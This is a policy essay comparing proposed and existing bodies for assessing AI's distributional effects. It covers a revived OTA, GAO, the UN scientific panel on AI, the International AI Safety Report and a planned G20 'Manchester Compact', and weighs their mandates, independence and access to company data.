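Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman, who both work on reforming Congress, proposed a hybrid in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2020), a paper for Harvard's Ash Center. Congress would fund both GAO's team and a new assessment office, and give them different work. As Duffany summarises their advice, the new office should cover ethics, borrow participatory methods from abroad, finish its reports sooner, serve ordinary members as well as committee chairs, and do more economic analysis. Its director would be more independent of the legislators who oversee it.

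Most of this plan responds to complaints about OTA. Ordinary members who benefited from the office would have a reason to defend it, and if one of the two bodies were closed, the other would remain. But having two bodies would revive the charge of duplication that Republicans used in 1995. A more powerful director could work faster and resist partisan staffing, but both parties would lose some of the control that reassured them. The plan comes closest to addressing how benefits are distributed in its economic analysis, but that analysis could be limited to total benefits unless the law required a breakdown by group.

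In 2025, Schuman told Duffany that technology assessment in Congress was in a poor state and that GAO would have to cut staff even if its budget stayed level. He still wanted an independent office with its own budget line, but found it "difficult to imagine this happening under the current circumstances".

In 2010 Richard Sclove proposed a network of universities, science museums and policy research groups that would combine expert analysis with panels of lay citizens. The partners launched it that year as Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology, and in 2014 it held forums in Phoenix and Boston on NASA's plans for an asteroid mission. Such a network does not depend on Congress, so Congress cannot abolish it. The network can also choose panellists who belong to no organised group.

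The network's weakness is its funding. Whoever pays for a forum has a large say in its topic, as the Danish Board of Technology found after it became a foundation. NASA risked little by hearing the public's views on asteroids. In AI, the developers are the clients with the most money, and a network that depended on their contracts would find it hard to ask the public how much of their profit should go to other people. The network also has no legal power to obtain a company's records.

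### An expert commission on frontier AI

American technology assessment offices work for American legislators, but many of the people who gain or lose from AI live elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four international bodies that might help: an expert commission to assess opportunities and risks, a governance organisation to set standards, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a research project to work on safety.

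Only the Commission on Frontier AI resembles technology assessment. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Experts from many countries would assess the evidence on topics including "the distribution of benefits", AI's uses in poorer countries, the effect of regulation on innovation, and dangerous capabilities. They would leave policy to governments. The hope was that states would find it easier to act together, and to act before harm occurred, if they accepted the same account of what AI was doing.

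Ho and colleagues saw two obstacles for the commission. The first was that it would have little research on advanced AI to draw on, whereas the latest IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. They suggested that the commission hold workshops and publish research agendas to encourage more. The second was political, because governments would want conclusions that suited them. Wide representation would make the commission more legitimate but might make it harder to agree on anything meaningful. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile but doubted that a broadly representative commission could achieve it. Smaller and less formal panels might keep up better with the pace of change.

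Three of the 11 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was an OpenAI contractor, all of which they disclosed on the paper. The co-authors advised choosing experts who work at the cutting edge. In AI, many of the best-qualified candidates would therefore be employees of the companies whose gains the commission would assess.

### How far the UN panel carries out the plan

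The United Nations now has something close to such a commission. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, the Inquirer reported. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors.

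The panel's form closely matches the proposal. Its members come from every region, with no more than two from any country, and they publish a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They can also issue short briefs on urgent subjects, which gives the panel some of the speed that Ho and colleagues wanted.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel a narrower remit, which is to analyse existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, excluding military uses. The distribution of benefits fits under impacts, but the mandate does not name it, so future members could drop the subject. Because the panel reviews existing research, it can do little for groups nobody has studied, except point out the gap.

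Even so, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its preliminary report that "the core unresolved question is distributional": who captures the surplus, and what happens to workers and developing economies. AI may narrow the gap between strong and weak performers at the same task while widening the gaps between firms, between countries, and between wage earners and owners of capital. A few companies dominate chips, cloud computing and the strongest models, so they can charge high prices even to firms outside the AI industry.

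The forecasts that the panel collected show that a legislator can learn little from totals about who gains from AI. A cautious forecast is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, but real wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. Nearly all of their disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than how fast AI would advance. Better predictions about the next model would therefore not settle the argument over who gains.

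The panel's comparison of the United States and Denmark is less convincing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a fall in young Americans' employment in payroll records, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concludes that institutions shape the outcome. That may be true, but the American result concerned only the youngest workers, while the Danish study covered workers of all ages and ended earlier, and these differences may explain part of the contrast.

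The panel pays more attention to poor countries than any parliamentary office does. It warned that research on AI's economic effects concentrates on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and that the findings may not hold where two thirds of the world's workers live. The subjects it listed for more investigation include the people who collect and label training data, such as workers in Nairobi, who have no committee in Washington to represent them. In November 2026 the panel followed up with a brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's finding that access alone is not enough, partly because systems perform much worse in many languages. A brief of this kind treats each country as a whole, though, so it would not show which of a country's citizens gained.

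### Speed and independence at the UN

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in about three months, through a three-day meeting and more than 60 video calls. The haste shows in places. For example, the body of the report puts roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940, but the summary gives the year as 1945 and omits that the figure is for the United States. According to the report's page, the next edition will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

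Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, examined the panel's independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce each round of reports, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summary, a stage the UN panel doesn't have. Developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel, but richer ones refused. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The resolution did not specify how the panel would write its rules of procedure.

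According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the panel's secretariat. The panel's report nevertheless names that office as the coordinator, with staff from several other UN bodies. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and nothing suggests that a donor influenced the text. But because the panel relies on voluntary donations, it could have to stop work if they ended, even if no one voted to close it.

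The panel's more immediate problem is that it lacks economists and data. It lists its members' fields as technical and applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and policy, ethics and impact, and does not mention economics. It asked developers to give national statistical offices more access for measuring AI's effects, but it cannot require them to. About 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, whose government voted against the panel.

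### A safety report and a compact

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and about 30 countries named advisers. The British government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition, in 2025, covered the concentration of the AI market and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. For 2026, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues narrowed the scope to emerging risks at the frontier. They kept a chapter on the labour market, where they found no effect on overall employment so far but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in fields such as writing.

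That narrowing makes sense for a safety report, and the UN panel can cover the rest. It also shows how easily a report can omit distribution when it isn't part of the mandate. A report on risks can include a clerk's job loss without covering what happened to the money the employer saved.

The newest proposal is an agreement between governments, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI able to improve itself had "come a lot closer in recent months". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. The prime minister's office also mentions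 beneficial use.

Beneficial use is a different subject from who benefits. An AI system that reads scans accurately is beneficial whether the savings go to patients or to the clinic's owners. The compact could still help an assessor, because governments that agreed on independent checks would have to decide who could inspect a developer's records. They could then extend the inspections to economic data. They have some time to consider this before the leaders meet, which the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) says will be on 27 and 28 November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants the international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law.

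### The six tests

| Candidate | Who may ask | Distribution in the mandate | Interests represented | Company data | Speed | Protection from closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived OTA | Committee chairs, the Board, the director | No, only "economic" and "social" effects | Both parties, experts, organised groups | Subpoena, with votes from both parties | One to two years, with interim papers | An act that did not save it in 1995 |
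| GAO's team | Mostly committees and their leaders | No | Experts whom GAO consults | Records tied to federal contracts | Short papers, or more than a year | Part of a large agency that is itself under threat |
| Graves and Schuman's hybrid | Ordinary members too | Ethics and economics, but not by name | Lay people as well as experts | Depends on the law that Congress passes | Faster than OTA, by design | Two bodies, so one could outlast the other |
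| Sclove's network | The partners and their funders | Social effects, but not by name | Lay citizens, universities, museums | None | Months for each forum | No state budget to lose, but needs grants |
| UN panel | UN member states, and the panel itself | "Impacts", which members took to include it | Scientists from every region | None | Yearly, with short briefs | Terms to 2029, voluntary funding |
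| International AI Safety Report | The governments that back it | No, apart from jobs as a risk | Experts and government advisers | None | Yearly, with updates | Goodwill of governments, chiefly Britain's |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | "Beneficial use" | Governments | Incident reports and safety checks, if agreed | No agreement before late 2027 | Does not exist yet |

Failures in the second column of tests would be the easiest to fix, since a legislature or the General Assembly could add distribution to a body's mandate with one sentence. Getting company data would be much harder. Only OTA could compel a developer to produce its records, and only once Congress had funded the office.

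GAO could start soonest, because it already has the staff and a bill that defines the question. Its work would also help the UN panel, which can use only published research. If GAO linked developers' usage records to US payrolls and published the totals, the panel could compare them with results from other countries. The panel currently has to assess global effects largely from studies of a few rich countries.

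### The case for leaving it to politics

Some people would reject every candidate on the list. They would argue that democracies use elections and bargaining to decide how much of the saving from AI should go to clerks and how much to shareholders, and that experts who publish a table of winners and losers influence that decision without having to win votes. Experts could do this easily, since a modest change in the weight given to poorer people turned a gain into a loss in the insurer's table.

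Experts may also end up serving the industry, even if no company bribes them. Oweke notes that industry pays for much of AI research, which steers it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. An honest panel reviewing that research can still have far more to review about productivity than about who profits. The pool of prominent experts is also small. Bengio helped write the commission proposal and now leads both international reports, so an error in his judgment could affect all three. He does not work for an AI company, but a successor might.

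Other institutions, such as unions and courts, can already force companies to change, and they have shifted money and power on a scale no technology assessment has matched. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated copies of their books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The same year, in a case brought by the US Justice Department, a judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini AI app.

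The objection is right that an assessment office should not decide how to divide the gains, but it is a weaker reason to have no office. Unions and courts also need facts, and they work hard to get them. The screenwriters' contract entitles their union to meet the studios at least twice a year to review how they use AI. The authors who sued Anthropic could settle because their lawyers obtained evidence of which pirated libraries the company had downloaded and could list nearly half a million books.

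These institutions also help only the people who can use them. Most private-sector workers in the United States have no union, and people who were never hired have no contract to negotiate and nobody to sue. Writers won compensation for pirated copies of their books, but the judge found that training on books the company had bought was lawful. The payments were therefore based on copyright law and had little to do with how much work each writer had lost. The Google case took five years and concerned competition in search, so it does not help a laid-off call centre worker.

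Capture is a danger whether or not a public office exists. Without one, unions and legislators will bargain using figures that the developers publish about themselves, such as Anthropic's Economic Index. A public office can at least publish its panel members' financial interests and let outsiders check its calculations. It can't remove the bias in what researchers choose to study, although it could fund some of the neglected research.

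American tax policy shows both the value and the limits of shared facts. In June 2025 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for both parties, published an estimate that the House's tax and spending bill would leave the poorest tenth of households about $1,600 a year worse off and the richest tenth about $12,000 better off. Republican leaders attacked the office's work, and Congress passed a revised version of the bill in July. The estimate did not change the outcome, but members voted knowing roughly who would gain and lose, and voters could hold them accountable.

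The budget office could make that estimate because the government has tax returns, benefit records and regular surveys of household income. For AI, developers and employers hold the comparable records. Any of the seven candidates, or a union or court that tried to do the job instead, would need a legislature to order companies to supply those records.
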